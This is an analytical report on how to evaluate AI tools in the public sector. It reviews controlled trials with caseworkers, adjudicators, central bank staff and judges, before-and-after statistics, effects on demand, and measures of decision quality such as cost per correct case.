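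The most consistent finding is that neurodiverse staff, such as those with dyslexia, autism or ADHD, reported benefits from Copilot. At the Department for Business and Trade, they were more satisfied with it than other users and more likely to recommend it. The department ran more than 30 such comparisons, so a few would look significant by chance, but staff in the other trials described similar benefits. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a user with ADHD said Copilot made it easier to concentrate when many people were talking. In the cross-government trial, a user with dyspraxia said it had made emails much easier. A user with a hearing disability at Business and Trade could relax in meetings because the transcript would catch anything they missed.

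These benefits hardly affect the average time saved, but they may justify a licence for people who save little time. The Australian Treasury recommends that any future rollout start with staff who can show a likely benefit, and suggests giving priority to those who face barriers at work.

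## Controlled trials with public servants

An official who reports that an AI assistant saved an hour is estimating how long the task would have taken without it. In a controlled trial, other officials do the same work without the tool, and researchers compare how long both groups take and how good the results are. Both groups work in the same months, so a change in the caseload affects them equally. Assigning officials to the groups at random guards against selection bias if the groups are large enough. The Digital Transformation Agency did not use random assignment in Australia's Copilot trial.

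*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes several trial designs, including parallel and crossover trials. In a parallel trial, each person works either with the tool or without it throughout. In a crossover trial, everyone does both, in random order. A crossover trial suits a small office whose staff differ greatly, because it compares each person's work with and without the tool. However, staff who use the tool first may remember what they learned from it when they later work without it.

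Even in a well-designed trial, chance can produce a gap between the groups. Researchers therefore report a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one they found if the tool made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

### Unemployment claims in Colorado

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin et al., 2026) reports a crossover trial that a Stanford team ran with the US Department of Labor and the Colorado Department of Labor and Employment, which administers the state's unemployment insurance. When someone claims unemployment benefits, an adjudicator must find out why they left their job. If the claimant and the employer disagree or leave out something important, the adjudicator sends them more questions, and the exchange can take weeks. Many adjudicators kept their own spreadsheets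 of questions to copy and adapt.

The team built a tool to help with this step. One language model reads the claim and suggests topics to follow up, such as an employer's accusation that the claimant slept on a night shift. The adjudicator picks topics or writes instructions, and a second model drafts questions that the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to.

Eight adjudicators tested the tool on 200 past claims from people who had quit their jobs. They handled ten claims a week, using the tool every other week. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without, which produced 788 drafts. The software recorded how long each draft took. Six of the department's quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what had written them, and judged which would be better to send. Some pairs included a draft by the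 model alone or the questionnaire that the department had originally sent.

| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Pairs compared |
|---|---|---|
| Trial staff with the tool or without it | No clear difference (p = 0.37) | 750 |
| Model alone or the original questionnaire | Model 54%, original 31%, the rest equal (p = 0.1) | 90 |
| Trial staff without the tool or the original questionnaire | Trial staff 56%, original 26%, the rest equal (p = 0.001) | 105 |
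| Trial staff with the tool or the model alone | Strongly in favour of staff with the tool (p < 0.001) | 202 |

The tool cut average drafting time by four seconds (p = 0.8). That p-value implies the trial could not rule out a saving or a loss of roughly half a minute per draft, but it found no sign of the large saving the team had expected. Yet all eight adjudicators rated the tool very or somewhat useful, and six said they would use it regularly.

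A department that had only the staff survey and the comparison of the model's drafts with its old questionnaires might well have bought the system. Those two findings are compatible with the controlled comparison, which found no gain, because the old questionnaires were a poor guide to what the trial staff would have written without AI. Suppose the old questionnaires deserve 50 points, the model's own drafts 60, and the trial staff's drafts 65 with or without the tool. These scores are invented, but they follow the order of the reviewers' preferences. Someone who compared the AI-assisted drafts with the old questionnaires would credit AI with a 15-point gain, even though the control group made the same gain without it.

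Staff can approve of a tool because it makes their work easier or more pleasant, even if it doesn't make it faster. Only half of these staff thought the tool saved time, and half said it often or sometimes led them to topics they might have missed. It helped them confirm quickly that there was little to ask about simple claims, but on complex claims they spent the time it saved on editing its draft. They changed the draft in 78% of cases, and the reviewers preferred the edited versions.

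Magesh and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why the staff did so much better in the trial than the department had done in the past. The participants, whom the department chose partly for their interest and availability, may have been more skilled than the average adjudicator. They also worked without a backlog and saw all the details of a claim on one screen. Or they may have taken more care because they knew that researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). Because the trial used a crossover design, adjudicators may also have learned from the tool which topics to raise and then raised them in their unaided weeks, which would hide part of the tool's benefit.

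The trial can't separate these explanations, but a buyer would want to know which is right. If the participants were unusually skilled, the tool might help ordinary staff more. If the single screen made the difference, the department could improve its questionnaires by redesigning its software, without any AI.

Magesh and colleagues think the model would probably improve quality in practice, especially when a surge in claims forces an agency to hire inexperienced staff. Their best evidence comes from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find new topics. Reviewers rated these two adjudicators' unaided drafts well below their colleagues', but the gap disappeared when they used the tool. If this pattern holds generally, AI could make a claimant's treatment depend less on which official handles the case. But the pattern comes from two people, whom the researchers grouped by their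 survey answers rather than their experience. An agency could test the idea directly by running the same trial with new recruits.

Adjudicators who followed up asked an average of 4.3 questions with the tool and 3.8 without it. The extra questions might prevent a second round of letters, or they might only give claimants more to answer. Nobody sent these questionnaires, so the trial could not measure the number of rounds, the time to a decision or the rate of appeals. Since the exchange of letters can take weeks, avoiding one round would matter much more to a claimant than faster drafting.

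### Good and bad advice in Los Angeles

The Colorado trial tested one tool at one level of quality, whereas Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, varied the quality. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for benefits but don't decide claims. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. The questions were deliberately hard, covering rules that government officials often get wrong. Random guessing would score 20% to 25%.

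A control group of 31 caseworkers saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and decided how many would be wrong, so some caseworkers saw only correct suggestions and others saw suggestions that were right barely half the time.

| Accuracy of the chatbot | Caseworkers | Their average accuracy | Gain |
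|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49% | – |
| 53% to 73% | 26 | 57% | 8 points |
| 80% to 93% | 17 | 73% | 24 points |
| 96% to 100% | 51 | 76% | 27 points |

Caseworkers with the best chatbots could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion, but they averaged 76%. Gosciak and colleagues call this gap the "AI underreliance plateau". Moving from a middle-band chatbot to a top-band one added only three points, so an office that pays for a slightly more accurate chatbot may gain little unless its staff also learn when to trust it. In this trial, caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04).

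To measure the harm from bad advice, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which they had a realistic wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without a chatbot answered 38% of these correctly. Correct suggestions raised their accuracy by 35 percentage points, and wrong ones lowered it by 18. If a chatbot is right with probability p, the average change is 35p − 18(1 − p) percentage points, which is positive when p is above about 34%. This explains how even the worst chatbots in the trial could help.

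The calculation is very different for easy questions. Caseworkers answered about 75% of these correctly on their own, and a right suggestion added only 10 points. A wrong one cut their accuracy by about two thirds, or 50 points. At those rates, a chatbot has to be right about 83% of the time to avoid lowering their overall accuracy. This threshold is rough because this part of the analysis included only four easy questions. Officials in government offices specialise in one programme and already know most of the routine answers, so they may gain less from good advice than these caseworkers did and lose more from bad advice.

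The chatbot improved accuracy but didn't save time. The median caseworker took 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, even though the suggestions appeared automatically. In an office, staff would also have to type a question and perhaps rephrase it. They would probably get worse answers too. The real chatbot that inspired the trial, built by the company Nava, answered 85% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly but only 76% when the same questions were open-ended.

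Nava also tested its chatbot in real use, in a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it. These users sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. Use was higher at sites that see many new clients quickly than at those that manage cases for a long time. The heaviest users tended to work at sites that took an active part in training and kept encouraging staff to use the chatbot.

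The pilot had a comparison group, but it was not randomly assigned, and the evidence that the chatbot reduced the burden on caseworkers was inconclusive. The case study's headline figure, an estimated 40% improvement in accuracy, comes from the experiment with prepared suggestions, not from checks on what caseworkers told clients during the pilot. If the pilot's questions were as hard as the experiment's, a gain of 24 percentage points on one question a week would give each user about one more right answer every four weeks. That may matter a great deal to the client, but it is a much smaller effect than "40%" suggests.

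### Documents and data at Ireland's central bank

Colorado's adjudicators and the Los Angeles caseworkers each did one kind of work. *Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) compares two, using a trial with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland, about 7% of its workforce. Participants chose a document task or a data task and completed a short exercise without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool that used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

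In the document task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's report on its finances and risks. In the data task, they answered questions about a large insurance dataset, which the control group received as an Excel file with ready-made summary tables. Graders marked both tasks without knowing which answers came from AI users.

| | With AI | Without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
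| Document quality (out of 4) | 2.21 | 1.89 | 17% better |
| Document time | 33 minutes | 50 minutes | 34% faster |
| Data quality (out of 40) | 32.3 | 36.5 | 12% worse |
| Data time | 33.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes | Not significant |

As a share of the marks available, the loss in data quality is nearly 11% and the gain in document quality is 8%, although the reported percentages make the gain look larger. Staff without AI lost 3.5 marks on the data task and AI users lost 7.7, so the tool more than doubled the marks lost. A manager who averaged the two tasks into a single "productivity" figure would miss this increase.

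Part of the improvement in document quality may come from how the researchers phrased the questions. They asked, for example, whether the firm had clearly documented its structure. On two such questions, 35% and 25% of the control group's answers amounted to a plain "yes" or "no", which earned at most one mark out of four. The AI tool usually wrote a fuller answer. The gain also fell from 0.32 marks to 0.23, an improvement of about 12%, once the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds and their scores on the first exercise.

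The time saving is large but uncertain, because participants timed themselves and about a quarter of the people who signed up didn't finish. Some AI users said they had spent time exploring the tool and checking its answers, so experienced users might be even faster.

### Why the results differ by task

On the document task in the Irish trial, AI helped most when the answer was in one section of the report and did worse when staff had to gather information from many places. The data task required exact figures, so a fluent answer with the wrong number received no credit. In its small observed sessions, the Department for Business and Trade also saw AI do better at summarising than at data analysis.

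AI's effect also depends on how well people do without it. Because participants chose their own task, the data task attracted many specialists, and the control group scored 91%, so AI could lower scores much more than it could raise them. AI had more room to improve scores in Los Angeles, where the control group got half the questions wrong. The Irish document results also fit this pattern. Staff who had scored in the bottom half on the first exercise raised their average from 1.38 to 2.12 with AI, although people selected for a low score often do better the next time anyway.

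A British government pilot tested a wider range of tasks, but with members of the public. The AI Security Institute's *AI and the future of work* (February 2026) gave 500 people recruited through the Prolific website one of four invented work tasks, with or without a leading model from early 2025. AI users scored 25% higher overall, with no significant difference in the time they took.

| Task | Quality | Time |
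|---|---|---|
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 22% better | No significant change |
| Drafting technical specifications | 23% better | No significant change |
| Organising and planning work | No significant change | No significant change |
| Interpreting information for others | No significant change | 42% less |

The institute suggests that AI helped with analysis that had a definite answer but not with planning, which required participants to propose a strategy. That can't be the whole explanation, since the Irish data questions had definite answers too. Human and AI graders also agreed least on the planning task, and inconsistent marking makes a real improvement harder to detect.

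The institute also reports a 61% rise in "points per minute", the score divided by the time taken. On this measure, 10 points earned in 5 minutes count the same as 20 points earned in 10, which would be a poor assumption for decisions on benefits. Only the task of interpreting information for others showed a significant gain on this measure, so the 61% figure is not a good estimate for office work in general.

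None of these trials covers policy advice, which takes up much of the working day in a ministry. Leigh and Wong (2024), in *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, registered a trial to test AI on this work. They planned to give 10 to 20 Australian public servants four fictional tasks of up to 30 minutes each, two with AI and two without, and have senior officials mark the answers. A trial that small could detect only a large effect. They expected to finish in October 2024, but the registry still lists the trial as ongoing, and no results appear to be public.

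### From set tasks to a working court system

Participants in all these trials worked on invented tasks or old cases, usually after little training, and many had volunteered. Nobody was waiting for their answers or had to deal with their mistakes later. The results therefore measure c0 − c1 and part of Q in the net-gain formula, for one task, and contain no information about the realisation share.

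The models are also out of date. The Colorado team used a small version of Meta's Llama 3 because the agencies required claimants' data to stay on the state's own computers. Current models are far better at analysing data than GPT-4o was, so the Irish loss on that task is weak evidence about what a bank would see today. Other findings should last longer because they concern people. A better model would not stop adjudicators from taking extra care in a trial or, by itself, make caseworkers better at recognising bad advice. Gosciak and colleagues partly avoided the objection that trials are too slow for fast-changing models. They fixed the chatbot's accuracy in advance, so an agency can measure a new model's accuracy and look up the corresponding result.

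A much larger trial followed real cases through Pakistan's courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that draws on Pakistani laws and rulings. They randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in 118 courts into three groups. One group received the tool and training in how to use it. Another received the tool and a general course on technology and law, and the control group took only the general course.

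Judges given the specific training used JudgeGPT four times as much as those given the tool but only the general course. The training also moved them towards improving and summarising text, and away from open legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. The researchers compared courts by their share of trained judges. At the median share, a district resolved 1,848 more cases a year, 6.3% above the average. Appeal rates fell slightly, and judges did not report spending more time on legal research or administration. According to The Decoder, an AI-based quality check rated trained judges' rulings better in 59% of comparisons, against 42% for the control group.

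This trial is the best evidence so far that AI can raise a public body's output without an obvious loss of quality. The researchers assigned judges at random but could count resolved cases only by district, so the result depends on differences among 118 courts rather than 1,559 people. The trial also measured the combined effect of the tool and the training judges received. Appeals are an incomplete measure of quality, since people who receive a wrong judgment may not be able to afford an appeal.

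The gain may be hard to reproduce elsewhere, because Pakistan has more than two million pending cases and fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. A judge who saves an hour always has another case to hear, which probably makes the realisation share unusually high. An office without a backlog would have to find another use for the time.

Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves $38.50, or at least $10 on cautious assumptions. They value the additional cases resolved at what Pakistan would have had to pay extra judges to resolve them. By the British Treasury's definition, that saving is cashable only if the government had budgeted for those judges and then didn't hire them. Otherwise the benefit is shorter delays for people with court cases.

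Few governments could now assemble a control group like the one in this trial, because only about a quarter of the judges were familiar with tools such as ChatGPT before it began. In the survey by Esnaashari and colleagues, 68% of public sector workers had used generative AI at work. A department where many staff already use AI would learn more about whether to buy a new system if the control group kept their existing tools.

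## Before-and-after figures from systems in use

Most offices that install an AI system never run a trial. They compare their records from before and after the launch and publish the difference. These figures cover every real case, and they include the approvals, corrections and interruptions that trials leave out. But a simple comparison assumes that results would have stayed the same without AI, so it credits AI with the effects of everything else that changed in the same period. In the Colorado trial, staff without the tool improved on the old records about as much as staff with it, so a before-and-after comparison would have been misleading.

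### Other reasons why waits get shorter

A lighter caseload has a surprisingly large effect on an office that is working near its limit. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, cases arrive at random and the office handles them one at a time. The average time from arrival to completion is then:

time in the office = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

If an office can finish 100 cases a week and 95 arrive, a case spends a fifth of a week there on average. If only 85 arrive, the average drops to a fifteenth of a week. The time falls by two thirds because about 10% fewer cases arrive, even though the staff work no faster.

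A shift toward easier cases also lowers the average processing time. Suppose simple claims take 10 days and complex ones 50. If the share of simple claims rises from 50% to 70%, the average falls from 30 days to 22, although neither kind of claim moves faster.

Clearing a backlog makes average processing times look worse at first and then better. Offices often record how long a case took when they close it, so closing hundreds of year-old cases raises that year's average. The next year's average is much lower, whether or not the office has bought new software.

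An office that hired many people shortly before its AI launch would also speed up afterwards as they learned the job. The National Audit Office's *Government workforce planning* (2026) describes a police recruitment programme whose planners assumed that recruits would be 50% effective in their first year and fully effective by their third. The auditors found this optimistic, partly because supervising recruits takes up experienced officers' time. A rule change, such as dropping a required interview, can shorten every case immediately.

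Other changes happening at the same time can also hide a gain. The British civil service had 555,000 staff at the end of 2025, the most since 2006, although departments had been giving officials AI assistants. That doesn't show that AI saved no work, because the tax authority alone added 4,570 people that year as it strengthened its compliance checks.

### Two control offices in Brazil

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) reports on two offices in the government of Brazil's Federal District. The first handles disciplinary cases in the health department, and many of its staff had trained in health rather than law. Gomes, who led the team, designed a 20-hour course on using free chatbots and built an assistant that drew on ten legal texts. Staff described a legal question to the assistant without names or case numbers, and it gave them an outline from which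 they wrote the decision themselves.

The average time per case fell by 18%, from 17.92 days in 2023 to 14.66 days in 2024. But the number of cases also fell by about 10%, from 1,752 to 1,581. Gomes describes the office as working at its limit in 2023, and a lighter load shortens waits most when an office is at its limit.

The baseline year was also unusual. In August 2023 another section sent over a batch of cases that were about to pass their legal deadline. Staff worked on their days off and issued 69 adjudications in a month, 17% of the year's total. This emergency probably delayed other cases and raised the 2023 average.

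Gomes acknowledges that new leadership and reorganised workflows arrived together with the AI method, and that the data can't fully separate their effects. Gomes counts all of 2024 as the year with AI, although the government's training school approved the course only on 22 July. Monthly averages would show whether cases had already sped up by then.

Some of the largest improvements also seem to come more from shorter queues than from faster writing. The time to answer information requests fell from 22.81 days to 1.38. Few replies take three weeks to write, so most of the time saved must have been time the requests spent waiting.

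Gomes converts the faster average into "released capacity" as follows:

- At the 2023 average, the 1,581 cases of 2024 would have taken 1,581 × 17.92 = 28,332 days.
- At the 2024 average, they took 1,581 × 14.66 = 23,177 days.
- The difference is 5,155 days. At 14.66 days per case, that is enough for 352 more cases, or 22% of the caseload.

These are calendar days, not days of work. The records system counts from when a case arrives until the office concludes it, including nights, weekends and any time when the file sits untouched. Dividing 23,177 days by the 366 days of 2024 gives about 63 open cases on an average day. At the old speed there would have been about 77, so the difference of 5,155 days is equivalent to about 14 fewer open cases on an average day.

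If each case needs four hours of work, 1,581 cases need 6,324 hours, whether a file stays in the office for 18 days or 15. Another 352 cases would need 1,408 more hours, and a shorter wait doesn't show that staff have those hours. The 22% comes from dividing one average wait by the other (17.92 ÷ 14.66 = 1.22), so anything that shortened the wait by as much would have appeared to release the same capacity.

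Gomes reports that the team stayed the same and its output of the five main types of document fell by 3%, from 5,308 to 5,139. But the mix changed, and the office issued 214 notices advising other sections how to prevent irregularities, up from 28. If those notices work, they may be worth more than the documents they replaced. They are also better evidence of freed time than the 352 cases.

The second office, which checks contracts and payments in the economic development department, has a stronger result. Between 2024 and 2025 its average time halved from 34 days to 17, while its caseload grew from 256 to 336, so a lighter load can't explain the improvement. Its technical reports rose 85%, from 66 to 122, but the increase is 49% when measured against the 82 it produced in 2023. Gomes argues that because a second office also improved, recovery from an unusual year is an unlikely explanation.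 That argument is weaker because 2024 was also a low year for the second office's reports.

Both offices probably improved, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from an energetic new manager. Gomes discloses that he proposed the method, taught the course, managed both offices and signed the report that supplies the first office's figures. The data come from an official system that outsiders can check, so the main problem is the comparison rather than the numbers.

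### Stronger comparisons

A government that can't run a trial can still introduce a system in phases. Offices start at different times, and those still waiting show what would have happened without it. Here is an invented example, with average days per case in three groups of offices:

| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, starts in April | 40 | 33 | 31 |
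| Group B, starts in July | 40 | 37 | 31 |
| Group C, starts in October | 40 | 37 | 35 |

AI made Group A four days faster in its first quarter. The group's total gain was seven days, but the groups without AI also became three days faster, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect. Group B provides a second test in July, and the gap between it and Group C is again four days. The government should choose the order in which groups get AI at random, because letting the most eager offices go first would reintroduce selection bias.

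Justice Transcribe, which summarises probation meetings, spread quickly during 2026. The Ministry of Justice had counted only about 150,000 of the tool's 1.2 million meetings by mid-February. If some offices adopted it months before others, the ministry could compare the two groups' caseloads and delays over that period.

When a system is already running, researchers can compare offices that have it with similar ones that don't, before and after the launch. If waits fall by ten days in an office with AI and by seven in one without it, the estimated effect is a three-day reduction. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that waits in both offices would have changed by the same amount without the AI, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether they changed by similar amounts in earlier years. The method fails if one office affects the other, for example by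 taking over some of its cases.

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) used this method with payroll records. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including teachers, office clerks and lawyers. At the end of 2024, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar people who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more. The records show that the users already earned more before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and that ChatGPT did not widen the gap. The 2024 figures alone are therefore not evidence that chatbots raise pay.

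Sometimes there is no similar office. A long series can then at least show where the figures were heading before the launch. The Brazilian health department's office has two earlier years:

| Documents issued | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 (with AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,885 | 1,684 | 1,408 |
| Official letters | 357 | 434 | 532 |
| Advisory notices | 8 | 28 | 214 |

Official letters rose by 23% in 2024, which Gomes presents as a gain that accompanied the method, but they had risen by 22% the year before without it. The number of decisions was also already falling. Only the number of advisory notices clearly departed from the earlier pattern. Two earlier years are too few to establish a trend, and an office with five years of monthly figures could make a much better estimate of the method's effect.

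### One slow step can cancel the gain

Productivity gains from AI tend to be smaller in studies closer to ordinary work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) reports gains of 20% to 60% in controlled trials and 15% to 30% in field experiments. Gains were generally lower in natural experiments, where researchers study a change they did not arrange. The studies cover different jobs, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a trial usually times one step, while completing a case takes several.

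Consider an invented office that receives 20 applications a day. Caseworkers draft each decision, and a manager who can approve 20 a day signs it. An earlier surge has left a pile on the manager's desk. Then AI halves the time an application spends in drafting:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Applications in drafting | 40 | 20 |
| Days in drafting | 2 | 1 |
| Applications awaiting approval | 160 | 180 |
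| Days awaiting approval | 8 | 9 |
| Total days | 10 | 10 |

Each draft reaches the manager a day earlier but waits there a day longer, so applicants would notice no difference. A study of the drafting team would still correctly report that drafting takes half the time. The realisation share is zero until the office changes something else. For example, if it let an experienced caseworker approve five simple applications a day, the backlog of 180 would clear in 36 working days.

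A London study of software that writes notes from doctors' conversations with patients shows both a real gain and the risk in scaling it up. Paperwork time fell by 51.7% and each doctor treated 13.4% more patients per shift, according to the UK government's 10-year health plan, as quoted by the National Audit Office. If paperwork had taken up 23% of doctors' time, the extra patients would account for all the time saved. If it had taken up 40%, doctors could have seen about 26% more patients, roughly twice the actual increase.

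The plan extends the result to all emergency departments in England and arrives at capacity for 9,259 more patients a day. That figure would hold only if doctors' time limits capacity in every department. Where patients are waiting for a scan, a nurse or a bed, writing notes faster may only move them to the next queue sooner.

### When better service changes demand

A faster or easier service attracts more applications. In the invented benefits office, AI cut the staff cost of a claim from £30 to £24. If a simpler online form then raises the number of claims from 100,000 to 125,000, the office still spends £3 million a year, so its budget can't be cut. The public gains if the extra 25,000 claims come from people who were entitled to help and had previously given up, but not if they are duplicates, which only add work.

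Demand can also fall when a service improves, because bad service creates extra work. *Due Process on Hold* (Daw, Pache and Zhou, 2026) presents a mathematical model of the call centre that handles applications for food assistance in Missouri. Applicants must complete an interview, and a court found that many lost benefits because they couldn't get through. Callers gave up on 32% of the calls that reached the interview queue. Since they had nowhere else to go, many called again.

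If everyone who hangs up calls back, 1,000 interviews generate about 1,470 calls (1,000 ÷ 0.68). If the share of abandoned calls falls to 10%, they generate about 1,110. Call volume drops by about a quarter, even though the same number of people need interviews. An office that introduced a chatbot in the same month could easily conclude, wrongly, that calls fell because the chatbot was answering people's questions.

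The usual formula for staffing call centres assumes that people who hang up don't call back, so it recommends too few staff. But Missouri also had trouble hiring and keeping staff. In a model fitted to court documents, the state could reach the same waiting time with fewer new staff if it also shortened calls or required people to renew their benefits less often. The state would still have to test this prediction.

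Approving more applicants also creates work later. Daw and colleagues cite a field experiment in Los Angeles in which applicants could call for an interview when it suited them, and approvals rose by 6%. Recipients in Missouri have to renew every 6 to 12 months, with another interview each time. An office there that approves more people this spring should expect more calls in the autumn, and a before-and-after study that ends in summer won't count them.

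### Where the saved hours went

The Danish study gives the best evidence of what happens to freed time across many workplaces. In an earlier version, users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour a week, according to *Generative AI's Productivity Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025). In the March 2026 version, Humlum and Vestergaard found no change in users' pay or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's release, and their estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. If users had cut their working hours by the 2.8% they reported saving, the records would show it.

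Employers that encouraged chatbots saw no change in staffing or wage bills relative to those that didn't. This held even where employers also provided their own chatbot and training, although 19% of workers there reported saving over an hour a day. This is strong evidence that chatbots had not yet produced cashable savings in payroll, but they may still have improved the amount or quality of work, which payroll data don't record. The data also end in December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since.

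Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks. About 30% spent more time on the task that AI had sped up, perhaps to do it better. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 12% of users had extra work because of them, and 8% had entirely new kinds of task.

Over a third of the new AI-related tasks involved reviewing what AI had produced or dealing with ethics and compliance. Another quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing rules for its use. This integration work may shrink once the tools are established, but people will have to check the output for as long as they use them. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly because they had to watch for and respond to pupils' use of AI.

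An overstretched service can absorb saved hours without any visible change. The National Audit Office reports that the prison and probation service needed about 5,400 more full-time staff to manage sentences than it had estimated. The Ministry of Justice's illustrative saving from Justice Transcribe, 200,000 hours in ten months, equals roughly 150 posts if a full-time year is 1,600 hours. Even if that estimate is right, the saving would cover less than 3% of a shortfall of that size, so the service would have no posts to cut even if probation officers used every saved hour well.

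### Savings that no budget could release

*Fault Lines* (Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues, 2026) reports the same experience in British councils, based on interviews with 17 officials, policymakers and specialists in the summer of 2025. Many described benefits, including time saved, better services and better work-life balance. But councils usually expressed the savings in hours, not as cashable budget reductions. One participant said a public authority had to prove a return on investment to justify the spending, but that this was "really hard to prove".

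Participants also said that councils rarely discussed counterfactuals, error rates, rework or backlogs when they considered AI. Lyu and colleagues conclude that some councils bought tools out of anxiety about falling behind. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest why before-and-after figures are so often weak. A council that never recorded its backlog or rework has nothing to compare later figures with.

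Even managers who want to turn freed time into lower spending or more output face practical limits. The National Audit Office mentions employment contracts, concern for staff wellbeing and people's own choices about how to spend the time.

All 17 main British departments have included savings from workforce changes in their plans for 2026-27 to 2028-29, and most expect some of these savings to come from digital tools and AI. The published plans don't explain how departments calculated the savings. In its May 2026 guide to AI, the National Audit Office concluded that experience in government and business had not yet confirmed promises of substantial financial savings for whole organisations.

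## Measuring the quality of decisions and services

Cost per case counts wrong decisions as completed work, although they often cost more than right ones because someone has to correct them later.

### Cost per correct case

The cost per correct case is what an office spends on deciding cases and correcting its mistakes, divided by the number of cases that end with the right decision. Suppose a benefits office spends £30 of staff time on each claim without AI and £24 with it. Without AI, 5% of its decisions are wrong, compared with 15% with AI, and each wrong decision costs £80 to correct.

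| Per 1,000 claims | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of deciding | £30,000 | £24,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 50 | 150 |
| Cost of correcting them | £4,000 | £12,000 |
| Cost per correct case | £34 | £36 |

The AI system is 20% cheaper per case but 6% more expensive per correct case. To break even, it would need an error rate of 12.5% or lower. A system that costs more to run can also come out ahead on this measure. One that cost £32 per claim and got only 2% of claims wrong would cost £33.60 per correct case.

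These figures assume that the office corrects every mistake. If it corrects only half, the AI system appears cheaper, at £32.43 per correct case against £32.82 without AI, because the office saves money by leaving people with wrong decisions. Per 1,000 claims, 75 people would be left with a wrong decision with AI and 25 without it. An office should therefore report its uncorrected mistakes alongside the cost, or add an estimate of the harm they cause.

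### Finding the mistakes

An office needs several measures of quality, because each can mislead on its own:

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of decisions | Experts decide a random sample of cases again | Reviewers who see the first decision tend to agree with it |
| Payment error rate | Auditors recalculate a sample of payments | People wrongly refused have no payment to check |
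| False approvals and false refusals | Reviewers record the direction of each error | A combined rate hides who is harmed |
| Appeals and reversals | Appeal records | People may not know how to appeal |
| Repeat contacts | Staff link calls and messages from the same person | People who give up stop calling |
| Waiting time | Records from the first attempt to the final answer | Blocked calls have no recorded wait |
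| Abandoned applications | Staff compare forms started with forms submitted | Ineligible people may be right to stop |
| Consistency | Testers submit the same case twice | A system that refuses everyone is consistent |
| Results by group | Analysts split the other measures by language, disability and so on | Small groups have too few cases in the sample |

The best starting point is to have experts re-examine a sample of decisions without knowing the original decision or whether AI played a part in it. If about 90% of decisions are correct, a random sample of 400 gives an estimate of that rate within about 3 percentage points. But a group that makes up 5% of claimants would contribute only about 20 of those cases, so the margin for that group would be about 13 points. To compare groups, the office has to sample extra cases from the smaller ones.

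Two systems can be equally accurate but treat people differently. Out of 1,000 claims, one system might wrongly approve 50 and wrongly refuse 10, while the other wrongly approves 10 and wrongly refuses 50. Both decide 94% of claims correctly, but the second leaves five times as many people without money they are owed. An office can also reduce its payment errors by demanding more proof from every applicant, which may drive away eligible people.

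Few appeals may mean that few people are able to appeal. Suppose two offices each wrongly refuse 100 people. One explains its reasons and takes appeals by telephone, and 40 people appeal and win. The other sends a vague letter with a long form, and only five people appeal and win, so it looks better when judged by successful appeals. The share of appeals that succeed is also ambiguous, because it rises if decisions get worse or if only people with strong cases appeal. Officials can lower it by conceding cases before a hearing. Re-examining refusals that nobody appealed against would show how many mistakes the appeal figures miss.

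### Waits, repeat calls and administrative burden

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) describes a service that got worse while one measure of its productivity improved. In the year to March 2025, the agency cut its call-centre staff by 22%, and calls answered fell by 17%. Based on year-end staff numbers, calls answered per agent rose by about 7%. But the average wait for an agent doubled to 31 minutes, and the share of calls answered within 15 minutes fell from 49% to 18%.

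The average wait covers only callers who reached someone. Callers abandoned 7.6 million of the year's 32.2 million calls, and the telephone system sent 8.6 million to automated services without offering an agent. In 2017 the auditors found that the agency pursued its target of answering 80% of calls within two minutes by blocking large numbers of calls. The agency later relaxed the target to 65% within 15 minutes.

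The agency reported that 77% of callers were satisfied, but it had surveyed callers from fewer than 2% of answered calls and nobody who failed to get through. Complaints about the service rose by 145% in three years.

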